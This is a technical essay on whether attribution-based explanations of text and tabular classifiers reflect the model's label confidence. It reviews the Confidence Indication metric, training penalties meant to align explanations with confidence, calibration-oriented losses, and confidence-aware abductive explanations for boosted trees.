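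With three labels, the output that the scores explain also matters. Suppose the scores explain the logits. If the predicted label leads each of its two rivals by 2, its probability is 0.79. If it barely leads one rival and leads the other by 4, the average lead is still 2, but the probability is about 0.50. The Saliency Distance also includes the largest and smallest differences, but it takes them for each word separately and then adds them up, so the totals may not equal the leads over the two rivals.

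If the scores explain the probabilities, the average difference is enough. Write p_k for the probability of the predicted label and p′_k for the probability of the same label on the blank text. Because the three probabilities sum to 1, the average difference, added up over the words, is

$$\overline{SD} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p_k - p'_k)$$

For a confidence of one third on a blank text and 0.90 on the prediction, this gives 0.85, and the calculation also works in reverse. The relation is a straight line, but logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve, so even perfect scores would leave errors of a few hundredths.

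### What a gradient measures instead

With two labels, p is the sigmoid of the log-odds z. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla p = p\,(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If two inputs have equally steep log-odds, the gradient of the probability is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99.

A regression could still use this reversed signal, as in the previous section's example, but the contrast between the labels removes it. The probability of "negative" is 1 − p, so its gradient is −∇p, which has the same length as ∇p and points the opposite way. A common way to turn a word's gradient into a single score is to take this length, the L2 norm. Every word then has the same score for "positive" as for "negative", so the Saliency Distance is zero for every input and the regression can only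 predict a constant.

Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes the factor p(1 − p), so the scores no longer shrink near certainty, but a plain gradient still doesn't indicate confidence. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the logit is the same weights for every input, so predictions at 0.51 and 0.99 have identical gradients. In a deeper network the gradient varies, but it still measures the logit's sensitivity to the input rather than its value. The L2 norms for the two labels may now differ, but probably not by much, because gradient descent with a softmax output changes the final weights of the two labels by equal and opposite amounts.

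When a complete method explains logits or log-odds instead of probabilities, its total attribution can grow without limit. This separates predictions with nearly equal probabilities. For example, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9.

Integrated gradients avoid the shrinking slope even when they explain the probability. When the probability is 0.99, the slope at the input is tiny, but the path from the blank text to the input crosses the region where the slope is large. As the log-odds rise from −0.2 to 4.6 along this path, the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.99, and the scores add up to the full increase of 0.54.

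### The 2020 comparison

Atanasova and colleagues trained three kinds of text classifier. One was BERT, a Transformer with 110 million parameters, pretrained on large amounts of general text. The others were a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, which processes text word by word. They trained each one on each of three datasets, using five random seeds. The test sets were 9,824 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, 199 film reviews and 2,748 tweets. The film results are based on very few reviews, some of which were needed to train the regression.

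The study compared nine ways of computing scores. Three are Shapley value sampling, LIME and occlusion. The other six come from three gradient methods, each used in two versions. Saliency uses the gradient as it is, InputXGradient multiplies it by the input, and Guided Backpropagation lets only non-negative gradients pass back through certain units of the network. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding, so a gradient method produces a list of values per word. One version reduces this list to a single score by taking its L2 norm, and the other takes its mean.

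These are the averages for BERT on e-SNLI. Lower is better in the first and last two columns of errors and scores. "Up-sampled" means the regression was trained on data with as many low confidences as high ones. Faithfulness is the area under the curve of the model's performance as the highest-scoring words are removed.

| Method | MAE | MAE, up-sampled | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.087 | 0.276 | 56.05 |
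| LIME | 0.068 | 0.136 | 48.14 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.071 | 0.158 | 56.05 |
| Occlusion | 0.074 | 0.224 | 55.24 |
| Saliency, mean | 0.078 | 0.269 | 37.98 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.078 | 0.259 | 38.01 |
| InputXGradient, mean | 0.079 | 0.242 | 56.98 |
| InputXGradient, L2 norm | 0.078 | 0.258 | 37.05 |
| Guided Backpropagation, mean | 0.080 | 0.242 | 53.43 |
| Guided Backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.078 | 0.258 | 38.01 |

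Without up-sampling, all nine methods are within 0.012 of each other. With up-sampling, LIME's error is about half that of random scores and Shapley value sampling's is 43% lower, while the gradient methods' errors are only 3% to 12% lower. LIME's lead over Shapley value sampling is doubtful, since both figures have a standard deviation of almost 0.03 across the five seeds. Both methods lead the gradient methods by much more than this standard deviation.

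Even with the best explanations, the predicted label confidence was sometimes far off. LIME's largest single error on this dataset averaged 0.368 without up-sampling and 0.395 with it. Random scores had a lower maximum error after up-sampling, 0.377, because a regression that always predicts a value near the middle of the range can never be off by very much.

Atanasova and colleagues report that LIME, Shapley value sampling and occlusion predict confidence best. They expected this because all three compute scores from how the model's output changes when words are changed. That can't be the whole reason, because occlusion often did no better than the gradient methods. For BERT on tweets, occlusion's up-sampled error was 0.247, in the middle of the gradient methods' range of 0.237 to 0.261. For the CNN on tweets and the LSTM on film reviews, occlusion had the highest up-sampled error of all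 nine methods.

Completeness fits the results better. The study has nine combinations of classifier and dataset. Shapley value sampling, the only method with exact completeness, had the lowest error in six of them, with or without up-sampling. LIME, which is approximately complete, had the lowest error for BERT on e-SNLI. A gradient method did best in the remaining two combinations, the CNN on film reviews and on tweets.

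For BERT, Shapley value sampling also needed about 330 times as much computation as the plain gradient on e-SNLI, and more than 4,000 times as much on the much longer film reviews. LIME needed about four times as much as the gradient on e-SNLI and about 750 times as much on the film reviews.

The lowest up-sampled errors came from the CNN and the LSTM, not from BERT. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that these two networks may be overconfident, which would make their uncertain predictions hard to detect. This is difficult to follow, since predictions that are hard to detect should raise the error. In their appendix, they also describe BERT as the model whose confidence is always very high. A simpler explanation is that BERT made few uncertain predictions, so the regression had few examples of what explanations look like when the model is uncertain.

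### A gradient method that does carry confidence

The gradient method that won was InputXGradient with the mean. These are the up-sampled errors for the CNN:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient, mean | 0.153 | 0.071 | 0.135 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.148 |
| LIME | 0.190 | 0.156 | 0.202 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| InputXGradient, L2 norm | 0.225 | 0.160 | 0.248 |

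Atanasova and colleagues note the exception without explaining it. The structure of the CNN suggests a reason. It consists of a convolution, units that replace negative values with zero (ReLUs), a step that keeps only the largest value from each filter, and a linear output layer. Each of these is linear as long as the same units stay active and the same values stay largest. Close to any one input, the whole network is therefore a linear function, with a logit of

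$$z = w_x \cdot x + c_x$$

where w_x is the gradient at x and c_x collects the constant terms. Multiplying the gradient by the input and adding up the products gives w_x · x = z − c_x. InputXGradient is thus complete for this network, apart from c_x. Taking the mean over the 300 numbers in a word's embedding only divides the total by 300, and the regression can undo that with a larger b.

The L2 norm destroys this relation because it discards the signs, so evidence against a label counts the same as evidence for it. Guided Backpropagation with the mean keeps the signs but doesn't multiply by the input. Its up-sampled error for the CNN on e-SNLI was 0.225, no better than the L2 variants. BERT and the LSTM multiply internal values by one another, so they are not linear near an input in this way, and InputXGradient with the mean lost most of its advantage on these two models. For the LSTM on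 e-SNLI, its error was 0.193, compared with 0.195 with the L2 norm.

This account works only if the study explained logits. The paper describes its scores as the gradient of "the output" without specifying which one. If the output were the probability, each total would be multiplied by p(1 − p). With c_x at zero, predictions at 0.55 and 0.99 would then have almost the same total, 0.050 and 0.045, and would be hard to distinguish with a regression. The CNN's good result makes logits more likely.

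Still, the errors are larger than the mathematics implies. Film reviews have two labels, so a complete method applied to the CNN's logits should have an error near zero, but InputXGradient missed by 0.071 on average and Shapley value sampling by 0.077 without up-sampling. Errors like these would arise if the model labelled the blank text confidently, or if the regression fit poorly on fewer than 199 reviews. The published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

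### The order reverses on faithfulness

The gradient methods with the L2 norm do best on the masking test of faithfulness. A lower score is better on this test, because it means that performance falls sooner when the top-ranked words are masked. For BERT on e-SNLI, InputXGradient with the L2 norm scored 37.1 and LIME scored 48.1. LIME, which revealed BERT's confidence best, was therefore worse at picking out the words on which BERT's performance depended.

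The same trade-off appears between two versions of one gradient method on the CNN. On all three datasets, InputXGradient with the mean carried more of the CNN's confidence than the L2 version but had worse faithfulness scores: 47 against 32 on e-SNLI, 62 against 49 on film reviews and 64 against 36 on tweets.

The two tests use different parts of an explanation. Confidence Indication uses the sum of the word scores, so it depends on their signs but not on which word has which score. In the example at the start, swapping the scores of "superb" (1.5) and "overlong" (−0.3) would leave the probability at 0.87. The masking test uses only the ranking of the words by score. An L2 norm ranks a word highly if the output is sensitive to it in either direction, and this seems to be a good guide to which words the model needs.

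The reversal is less certain for LIME than the averages suggest. LIME's faithfulness score for BERT on e-SNLI has a standard deviation of 10.8 across seeds, about as large as the gap between its score and InputXGradient's. On tweets the gap is smaller, 42.2 against 37.0. On film reviews, even the best method for BERT scored 49.05, hardly better than the 49.26 for random scores, so that dataset is little help in ranking the methods.

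Saliency's mean and L2 versions have almost the same faithfulness for BERT (37.98 and 38.01), while for the other two gradient methods the mean is far worse. The software may have taken absolute values before averaging, which would make the mean ignore signs, as L2 does, but the paper doesn't mention such a step.

### Two oddities in the published tables

Shapley value sampling and random scores have the same faithfulness score for BERT on e-SNLI, 56.05, with the same standard deviation, 0.71. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, because the Shapley scores on this dataset were clearly not random. Their agreement with human rationales was 0.511, compared with 0.297 for random scores. Until somebody reruns the test, the faithfulness score on e-SNLI can't support the claim that Shapley value sampling is unfaithful, although its score of 53.0 on tweets is also much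 worse than the 37 to 39 for L2 gradients.

The other oddity is that all three classifiers share a single row of random scores. On e-SNLI that row probably comes from BERT, as the previous section argued, but on film reviews it seems to come from the CNN. The random scores there have errors of 0.130 without up-sampling and 0.160 with it, and six of the CNN's nine methods match both figures to within 0.001. I would expect that match if the random row came from the CNN and those six methods gave the regression no useful information.

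The random row is then the wrong baseline for BERT on film reviews. By that baseline, eight of the nine methods would be worse than random after up-sampling, with errors between 0.184 and 0.198 against 0.160. More likely, BERT's own random baseline would have been higher. Comparisons between methods on the same classifier don't depend on this row, so LIME and Shapley value sampling still have an advantage over the gradients. The percentages by which each method improves on random scores are less reliable.

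### Newer evidence

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Confidence Indication test on newer models, so the results above describe three classifiers from 2020, and only the mathematics applies directly to newer ones. Two recent studies address related questions.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether SHAP explanations are more stable for confident predictions. They counted predictions as confident if the probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and as uncertain if it was between 0.4 and 0.6, then measured how much repeated explanations of the same prediction differed. Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions. But the feature rankings for confident predictions sometimes varied as much as a randomised baseline or more, and on GMSC, a credit dataset, explanations for several types of model were less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain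 ones. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to small scores, which can leave neighbouring features in the ranking nearly tied.

Under completeness, a confident prediction can have small scores because the scores add up to the prediction's distance from the baseline, and the baseline may itself be close to certainty. If a lender's model gives nearly every applicant a low risk of default, a typical applicant's scores sum to almost zero, even though the model is very confident. In a dataset where the baseline is balanced, the same total would mean a label confidence of about 0.5.

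*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests whether an explanation adds anything to the model's confidence when predicting which decisions are wrong. For two X-ray classifiers, the study made this prediction from the classifier's margin and the agreement between its predictions for altered copies of the same image. It then added a measure computed from the saliency map, the image version of a heat map over words, and recorded the change in AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a wrong decision as more suspect than a right one. For findings the classifiers had flagged, the change across three datasets ranged from −0.023 to +0.005, and the confidence intervals ruled out any gain above 0.011. Refitting the combination separately for each dataset didn't help either.

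This null result could mean that the saliency maps carried the classifier's confidence so well that they only duplicated the margin, or that they carried none of it. Testing Confidence Indication on the same maps would distinguish these two possibilities.

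## Can training close the gap?

Attribution methods explain a classifier without changing it. The alternative is to train the classifier so that its explanations indicate its confidence. Atanasova and colleagues tried this in 2021 by adding a penalty to the training of a model that selects its own evidence sentences. On two of three datasets, the penalty at least halved the average gap between the label confidence and the score of the top sentence. But the published results don't rule out that the gap may have shrunk without the explanations carrying any more information about the model's confidence.

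### A model that labels and explains together

The input is a claim, or a question with a proposed answer, followed by the sentences of a document. In the paper's example, from MultiRC, the question is "What is Bernardo's last name?", the proposed answer is "Smith", and the document is a dialogue that implies the name is Flynn.

A marker precedes the question and every sentence in the input. For each marker, BERT outputs a list of numbers that summarises the text after it. Because BERT processes the whole input together, the summary of "Call me Bernardo" can also reflect who is speaking to whom in the lines before it.

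Two small networks, or heads, use these summaries. The explanation head scores each sentence with the probability that it is evidence for the predicted label. The label head applies softmax to compute a preliminary probability for each label from the summary at the question's marker. The model multiplies the preliminary label prediction by the sentence scores to get its final label confidence, although the paper doesn't specify how it multiplies the prediction by a whole list of scores.

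The multiplication follows from a formula for the probability of a label y and a set of evidence sentences e, given the input x:

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\; p(y \mid e)$$

This is valid only if the label depends on the input through the evidence alone. The network doesn't enforce that. The label head works from a summary of the full text, so the model can base its label on sentences that it doesn't show to the reader.

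Training minimises the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the labels and one for the sentences that human annotators marked. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so it falls as that probability approaches 1. On MultiRC, the rationale is every sentence with a score of at least 0.5. On FEVER and the film reviews, it is only the highest-scoring sentence, because those documents often have several alternative rationales.

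### The Confidence Indication loss

The added penalty reduces the sentence scores to four statistics: their maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation. A linear layer turns these into a predicted label confidence p̂, and the loss is the distance between this prediction and the model's actual label confidence p:

$$\hat{p} = w_1 s_{\max} + w_2 s_{\min} + w_3 s_{\text{mean}} + w_4 s_{\text{sd}} + b \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{CI} = |p - \hat{p}|$$

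The network learns the weights w and the constant b along with its other parameters. Atanasova and colleagues add the penalty to the other two losses without a scaling factor.

In the Bernardo example, the model rejects "Smith" with a confidence of 0.9. The paper shows scores for seven sentences: 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Their maximum is 0.9, their minimum 0.1, their mean 0.44 and their standard deviation 0.26. Suppose the layer has learned the weights 0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 and the constant 0.1. It then predicts

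$$\hat{p} = 0.54 - 0.02 + 0.133 + 0.052 + 0.1 = 0.805$$

and the loss is |0.9 − 0.805| = 0.095. The top sentence's score equals the label confidence, so the direct gap used in the evaluation is already zero, but training would still change the model.

Training could close the gap by changing the layer's weights, raising the sentence scores, or lowering the label confidence from 0.9 towards 0.805. With the invented weights, raising the top sentence's score by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.007. Lowering the label confidence by 0.01 would lower the loss by 0.01, whatever the weights.

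This pull on the label confidence is about as strong as the pull from the ordinary label loss. For a correct prediction, the label loss is −ln p, which pushes p upwards with a strength of 1/p, or 1.11 at p = 0.9. If p̂ is below p, the Confidence Indication loss pushes p downwards with a strength of 1, leaving a net upward push of 0.11. If p̂ is above p, both losses push p upwards and their strengths add. The penalty therefore draws label confidences towards the layer's predictions.

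The four statistics also ignore which sentence has which score. If "It amuses me" had the 0.9 and "Call me Bernardo" the 0.3, all four statistics and p̂ would stay the same. The loss can reward scores of the right size, but it can't show which sentences are evidence. That information has to come from the human annotations or the label loss.

The penalty uses the absolute difference (an L1 loss) instead of the squared difference because Atanasova and colleagues didn't want to penalise outliers, such as inputs with a sentence that strongly supports the opposite label. A model has reason to be uncertain on those inputs. In the earlier example with nine predictions at 0.98 and one at 0.55, a layer that outputs a constant minimises the L1 loss by outputting 0.98, so the uncertain prediction doesn't affect the best constant. A squared loss would be lowest at the average, 0.937.

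### How far the gap closed

The evaluation measures the direct gap on inputs that the model didn't see in training. These are the average gaps, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Training | FEVER | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.10 (0.17) | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.12 (0.09) |
| With the penalty | 0.05 (0.09) | 0.04 (0.09) | 0.05 (0.10) |

Training that targeted the gap reduced it by 50% on FEVER, about 20% on MultiRC and 58% on the film reviews. Atanasova and colleagues call this a control experiment, since training that targets a property should improve it.

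The averages can be reliable even though most of the standard deviations are larger than the averages. If the deviations describe the spread over individual inputs, as their size suggests, the uncertainty of an average over FEVER's 6,111 test claims is about 0.002. With 200 film reviews it is about 0.007, far less than the fall of 0.07. The fall on MultiRC, from 0.05 to 0.04, is harder to judge because the paper rounds to two decimals, and a fall from 0.046 to 0.044 would look the same. The paper doesn't report how much the gap varies between training runs.

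The standard deviations matter more for someone reading a single explanation. A gap can't be negative, so a deviation twice the average means a minority of inputs have large gaps. For instance, if 80% of film reviews had no gap and 20% had a gap of 0.25, the average and deviation would match the trained model's.

On the film reviews, the average gap fell by more than half while the spread stayed about the same. The top scores may have initially been too low by a similar amount on most reviews, and training may have removed this common offset without fixing the worst cases. A fixed correction to the scores, applied after training, might have achieved much of the same reduction in the average gap.

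### The effect on labels and rationales

Atanasova and colleagues tested two other penalties, one for faithfulness and one for Data Consistency. The table gives the F1 score for labels and then for rationales. F1 combines the share of the model's selections that are correct with the share of correct items that it selects, and its maximum here is 100. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

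| Training | FEVER | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | 89.3 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 78.3 | 87.4 / 73.8 |
| Confidence Indication | 87.9 / 93.8 | 70.6 / 78.1 | 89.9 / 74.3 |
| Faithfulness | 89.5 / 93.3 | 71.0 / 78.6 | 89.1 / 74.9 |
| Data Consistency | 89.7 / 94.4 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 90.0 / 74.0 |
| All three | 89.6 / 94.3 | 70.5 / 79.6 | 89.9 / 74.4 |

The Confidence Indication loss barely affected the rationales. This is expected on FEVER and the film reviews, where the rationale is the highest-scoring sentence, because scores can move closer to the label confidence without changing which sentence scores highest.

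With the penalty, label accuracy on FEVER fell from 89.4% to 87.9%, or about 92 more mislabeled claims in a test set of 6,111. The F1 score varied by 1.0 between seeds with the penalty, so three runs are too few to establish that the drop is real, but there is no reason in these results to expect a benefit. On MultiRC, the change is within the variation between seeds.

The gain of 2.5 points on film reviews is the most impressive in the comparison, but also the least secure, because the test set is small. DeYoung and colleagues list 200 reviews in it, and accuracy rose by the same amount as F1, so the gain amounts to five reviews per run. The variation between seeds is small (0.4 and 0.7 points), but it doesn't reflect the uncertainty from testing on so few reviews, because every run uses the same 200. Even if five reviews had changed from wrong to right and none the other way, a sign test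 on one run would give a p-value of 0.06.

There is also little reason to credit this gain to the link with confidence. Each of the three penalties raised label F1 on the film reviews to between 89.1 and 90.0, although they target different properties. An ordinary BERT classifier without rationales already scored 90.1 there. The joint model may have overfitted the 1,600 training reviews, in which case almost any added constraint might have helped.

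### The two rival penalties

The Faithfulness loss picks sentences at random, each with a probability equal to its score. The model then predicts the label twice, once from the picked sentences and once from the rest. The loss rewards the model when the picked sentences preserve the original label and penalises it when the rest do. A further term penalises picking much more or less than a set share of the document.

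On FEVER, this loss raised the share of claims that keep their label when the model is given only the selected sentences from 85.1% to 97.4%. The gains were small on MultiRC (81.7% to 82.3%) and the film reviews (94.8% to 96.6%). But on FEVER the model also got both the label and the evidence right less often (75.4%, down from 80.1%). Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the choice of one sentence is ambiguous when several pieces of evidence are valid. The target share of selected sentences may also have contributed, since they set it at half, while human rationales cover about 20% of a FEVER document.

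The Data Consistency loss masks a few random words (ten in FEVER and MultiRC documents, one in film reviews) and penalises any resulting change in the sentence scores. Among the penalties used alone, it gave the best label F1 on all three datasets and the best rationale F1 on two. The paper's text reports a gain of up to 2.5 points on rationales, but its table shows at most 1.1.

If the goal is better labels or better evidence, Data Consistency is clearly the better choice. The case for the Confidence Indication loss depends on its effect on the gap. Atanasova and colleagues report the gap only for the model without added penalties and the one with the Confidence Indication loss. Data Consistency might therefore have narrowed the gap too, or the Confidence Indication loss might work less well when all three penalties are used together.

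### Training without human rationales

The penalties need no annotations, so they could in principle replace human rationales. They didn't. These are the rationale F1 scores when the model trained without the annotators' marks, with standard deviations over seeds:

| Training | FEVER | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 56.1 ± 0.4 | 34.8 ± 7.6 | 50.0 ± 1.8 |
| Confidence Indication | 57.5 ± 0.4 | 25.4 ± 3.4 | 60.0 ± 1.6 |
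| Faithfulness | 51.6 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 5.2 | 64.6 ± 0.4 |
| Data Consistency | 46.9 ± 0.4 | 38.1 ± 3.2 | 63.8 ± 1.2 |

With human rationales, the same model reached 93.9, 78.3 and 73.8. The Confidence Indication loss helped a little on FEVER and considerably on the film reviews, but probably hurt on MultiRC. These mixed results are unsurprising because the loss doesn't depend on which sentence has which score. Atanasova and colleagues blame the joint encoding. When BERT reads all the sentences together, each sentence's summary contains information from the others, so all of them can seem equally important.

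Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, avoid that problem by pairing the claim with one sentence at a time and using BERT to compute label logits for each pair. The largest logit determines both the rationale sentence and the predicted label. During training, a softmax over the sentences gives the most weight to the losses of the sentences with the largest logits, so the model has to favour sentences from which it can predict the label well. Trained without annotated rationales, the single-sentence version reached a rationale F1 of 79.7 on FEVER. This is only loosely comparable with the joint model's 57.5, because the two papers average F1 differently.

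In this design, the label and the rationale come from the same number, so connecting them takes no extra loss term. The connection still isn't perfect. A sentence with logits of 5 and 4 ranks above one with logits of 3 and −3 because 5 is the largest value, even though the first sentence gives its label a probability of only 0.73 and the second gives its label 0.998.

Using a single sentence can also make the labels worse. On film reviews, the version without annotations scored 53.3 for labels, against 90.1 for ordinary BERT. Glockner and colleagues mainly attribute this to the reviews containing evidence for both labels. In the invented review with superb acting and a dreadful script, the best positive sentence alone gives a confidence of 0.95, while the review as a whole warrants 0.55. A model that labels the review from that sentence alone is far too confident, even though there is no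 confidence gap between its label and its explanation.

### What else could have closed the gap

A smaller gap is consistent with very different changes in the model. The following invented figures show four predictions before training with the penalty, and two models that might result from it:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: label confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | |
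| Before: top sentence score | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Model A: label confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | |
| Model A: top sentence score | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Model B: label confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 | |
| Model B: top sentence score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Both models reproduce the published improvement on film reviews, where the gap falls from 0.12 to 0.05. Model A's explanation is now informative enough for a reader to tell that the fourth prediction is uncertain. The gap in Model B narrowed because the label confidence rose closer to that of the explanation, which is as uninformative as before.

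Model B could realistically occur. If the layer predicts 0.95 for every input, the Confidence Indication loss raises the confidence of the fourth prediction, and the label loss does the same if that prediction is correct. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that both confidences can change, and they give an example of a film review whose label changed while its explanation stayed the same.

The most direct control would be to stop the penalty from changing the label confidence. Training software can treat p as a fixed number when it computes the penalty's gradient. But the sentence scores also affect the final label confidence, so the targets would also have to be the label confidences of a separate, already trained model. If the gap still narrowed, the explanation must have changed.

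An easier check is to publish the average and spread of both confidences before and after training. The spread of the label confidences is unchanged in Model A but has shrunk in Model B. The up-sampling from the 2020 study would also help, but it wouldn't be enough because Model B has hardly any uncertain predictions left to up-sample. One would have to measure the gap on the inputs where the original model was uncertain. The 2021 paper contains neither kind of result, and Atanasova reprinted its figures in the 2022 thesis without adding one.

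Because the training objective differs from the evaluation measure, it is also unclear how the layer uses the sentence scores. The learned weights would show how much it relies on the top score, or whether it ignores the scores and outputs little more than its constant b. A shuffling test would settle the second point by giving the layer the sentence scores of a randomly chosen other document. If its error hardly grows, the scores weren't contributing.

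Even if the label confidence did change, that could be an improvement. A model that is right 71% of the time on MultiRC should make many predictions with confidence well below 0.95, so a penalty that lowered its confidence might make it better calibrated. Atanasova and colleagues describe their loss as re-calibrating the model, but they report no calibration error. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), a later study of how rationales affect a model's performance and reliability, uses expected calibration error to measure calibration.

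Reporting the average label confidence would have helped, because the expected calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If the MultiRC model's average confidence were 0.95, for example, its calibration error would be at least 0.24. A gap of 0.04 between label and explanation would then mean both were similarly overconfident.

### Other losses that involve explanations

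Many training methods adjust a model's importance scores but are not designed to match them to its confidence. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), for instance, computes integrated gradients for a small classifier during training and penalises differences from word scores obtained elsewhere. It normalises both sets of scores before comparing them, which would usually discard the total that reflects the model's confidence. The method can teach a model which words to rely on, but this comparison does not train the strength of an explanation to follow label confidence.

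*Calibration Meets Explanation* (Li, Hu and Chen, 2022) comes much closer. Its method, CME, uses the intuition behind the 2020 study, that low confidence should go with low importance scores, to improve the model's calibration.

CME computes a score for each word from the network's attention weights, which govern how much the network draws on each word, multiplied by their gradients. It makes the scores positive and normalises them to add up to 1. For each input, it then multiplies the L2 norm of the scores, ‖a‖, by the label confidence p:

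$$t = \lVert a \rVert_2 \cdot p$$

Within a small batch of training examples, CME compares every wrongly classified input i with every correctly classified input j and adds the penalty max(0, tᵢ − tⱼ)², where t is the norm multiplied by the confidence. If a wrong prediction has a norm of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, its t is 0.45. If a correct one has a norm of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.8, its t is 0.32, and the penalty for the pair is 0.13² ≈ 0.017. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model less confident when it is wrong, or by changing the word scores.

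Because the scores always add up to 1, the norm measures how concentrated they are. Li and colleagues instead describe it as the magnitude of the explanation. In a text of 16 words, the norm is 0.25 if all the scores are equal and 1 if one word has the entire score. Concentration is another meaning of explanation confidence, but it fails on texts with many good reasons for a label. A review full of praise could have evenly spread scores even though a confidence of 0.99 in the label is justified.

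The results cover only calibration, so they don't show whether CME also narrows the confidence gap. With CME, BERT's expected calibration error on SNLI, the sentence pairs underlying e-SNLI, fell from 0.025 to 0.011, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. On two other datasets, the error fell from 0.027 to 0.017 and from 0.025 to 0.012. Rescaling the ordinary model's logits by one fitted factor gave errors of 0.011, 0.010 and 0.009 on the three datasets, without involving explanations.

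CME helped more on inputs unlike the training data, but only when combined with rescaling. BERT trained on SWAG, a commonsense dataset, had a calibration error of 0.126 on HellaSWAG, a harder one. The error was 0.128 with rescaling alone, 0.116 with CME alone, and 0.021 with both.

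## Can an explanation be built to state or guarantee a confidence?

A training penalty can bring explanations closer to the model's confidence on average, but it doesn't guarantee a match for any single prediction. Other methods include a confidence in the explanation, either as a guaranteed minimum or as a number reported with the importance scores. The guarantees cover different things, and some are weaker than they first appear.

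### Explanations that fix the label

An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's label, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal, so removing any value from it would break the guarantee. For some types of model, a logic solver can prove that the guarantee holds, whereas LIME and SHAP explanations come with no such proof.

The proof covers only the label. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) point out in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* that inputs that share an abductive explanation can have very different label confidences. Their method is for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The model predicts one label if the total score S is positive and the other if it is negative. The sigmoid function turns S into a probability.

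Suppose a lender's model has three trees, one for each feature:

| Feature | Good value | Bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Income | high: +2.0 | low: −2.0 |
| Debts | none: +1.0 | some: −1.0 |
| Job | permanent: +0.5 | temporary: −0.5 |

An applicant with three good values has a score of 3.5, so the model approves the loan with a label confidence of 0.97. The abductive explanation is "high income" alone, because even with debts and a temporary job the score would be 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is still positive. But that score gives a probability of only 0.62, so the same explanation applies to approvals at 0.97 and 0.62.

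Chagas and colleagues call the worst score among all matching inputs the Minimum Confidence Threshold (MCT). For an explanation E of a positive label, it is

$$\text{MCT}(E) = \min_{x' \text{ matches } E} S(x')$$

and for a negative label it is the maximum. A confidence-aware abductive explanation is a minimal set of values whose MCT reaches a chosen threshold. The study sets this threshold at 25%, 50% or 75% of the explained input's own score. For the loan applicant, the results are:

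| Requirement | Lowest allowed score | Explanation | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 0 | income | 0.62 |
| 25% of the score | 0.875 | income, debts | 0.92 |
| 50% of the score | 1.75 | income, debts | 0.92 |
| 75% of the score | 2.625 | income, debts, job | 0.97 |

The percentages apply to the score and not to the probability. Half of 3.5 is 1.75, which is a probability of 0.85.

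The algorithm starts with all the applicant's values and tries to drop them one at a time. At each step, a solver finds the worst score that the remaining values allow, and the algorithm drops the value if that score still meets the threshold. One pass is enough, because dropping further values can never improve the worst score. The order can change the explanation, however. At 25%, trying to drop the job first gives the explanation in the table. Trying to drop the debts first gives "high income, permanent job", which is just as short but guarantees only 0.82.

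### What a stronger guarantee costs

Chagas and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets, with 100 inputs per label. These are the average guaranteed confidences for the positive label, with the average number of features in the explanation in brackets:

| Dataset | Label confidence | Label only | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.84 | 0.59 (3.5) | 0.70 (4.0) | 0.77 (4.4) | 0.81 (5.3) |
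| Adult | 0.87 | 0.58 (4.9) | 0.71 (5.1) | 0.79 (5.6) | 0.84 (6.7) |
| Mushroom | 0.99 | 0.62 (3.3) | 0.91 (4.7) | 0.97 (6.0) | 0.99 (8.0) |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.52 (13.3) | 0.71 (15.2) | 0.83 (17.5) | 0.89 (19.1) |

On Spambase, an ordinary abductive explanation guarantees a confidence of barely more than 0.5 for emails that the model classifies with an average confidence of 0.92.

On Adult, a census dataset, the 50% threshold raises the guaranteed confidence by 0.21 and lengthens the explanation from 4.86 to 5.60 features, or by 15%. Chagas and colleagues report the increase in length as under 6% because they measure it as a share of the dataset's 14 features. For the negative label, confidence rises less, by 0.15, and the explanation grows more, by 21%. On Mushroom, the 75% threshold more than doubles the explanation's length.

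A stronger guarantee can also change which features the explanation includes. For one Adult input with a label confidence of 0.98, the ordinary explanation has five features and guarantees a confidence of 0.51. The 50% version has six features and guarantees 0.89, but it drops age and occupation and adds marital status, working hours and capital losses. The search found a different explanation of the same length with a stronger guarantee for between 1% and 34% of inputs, depending on the dataset and label.

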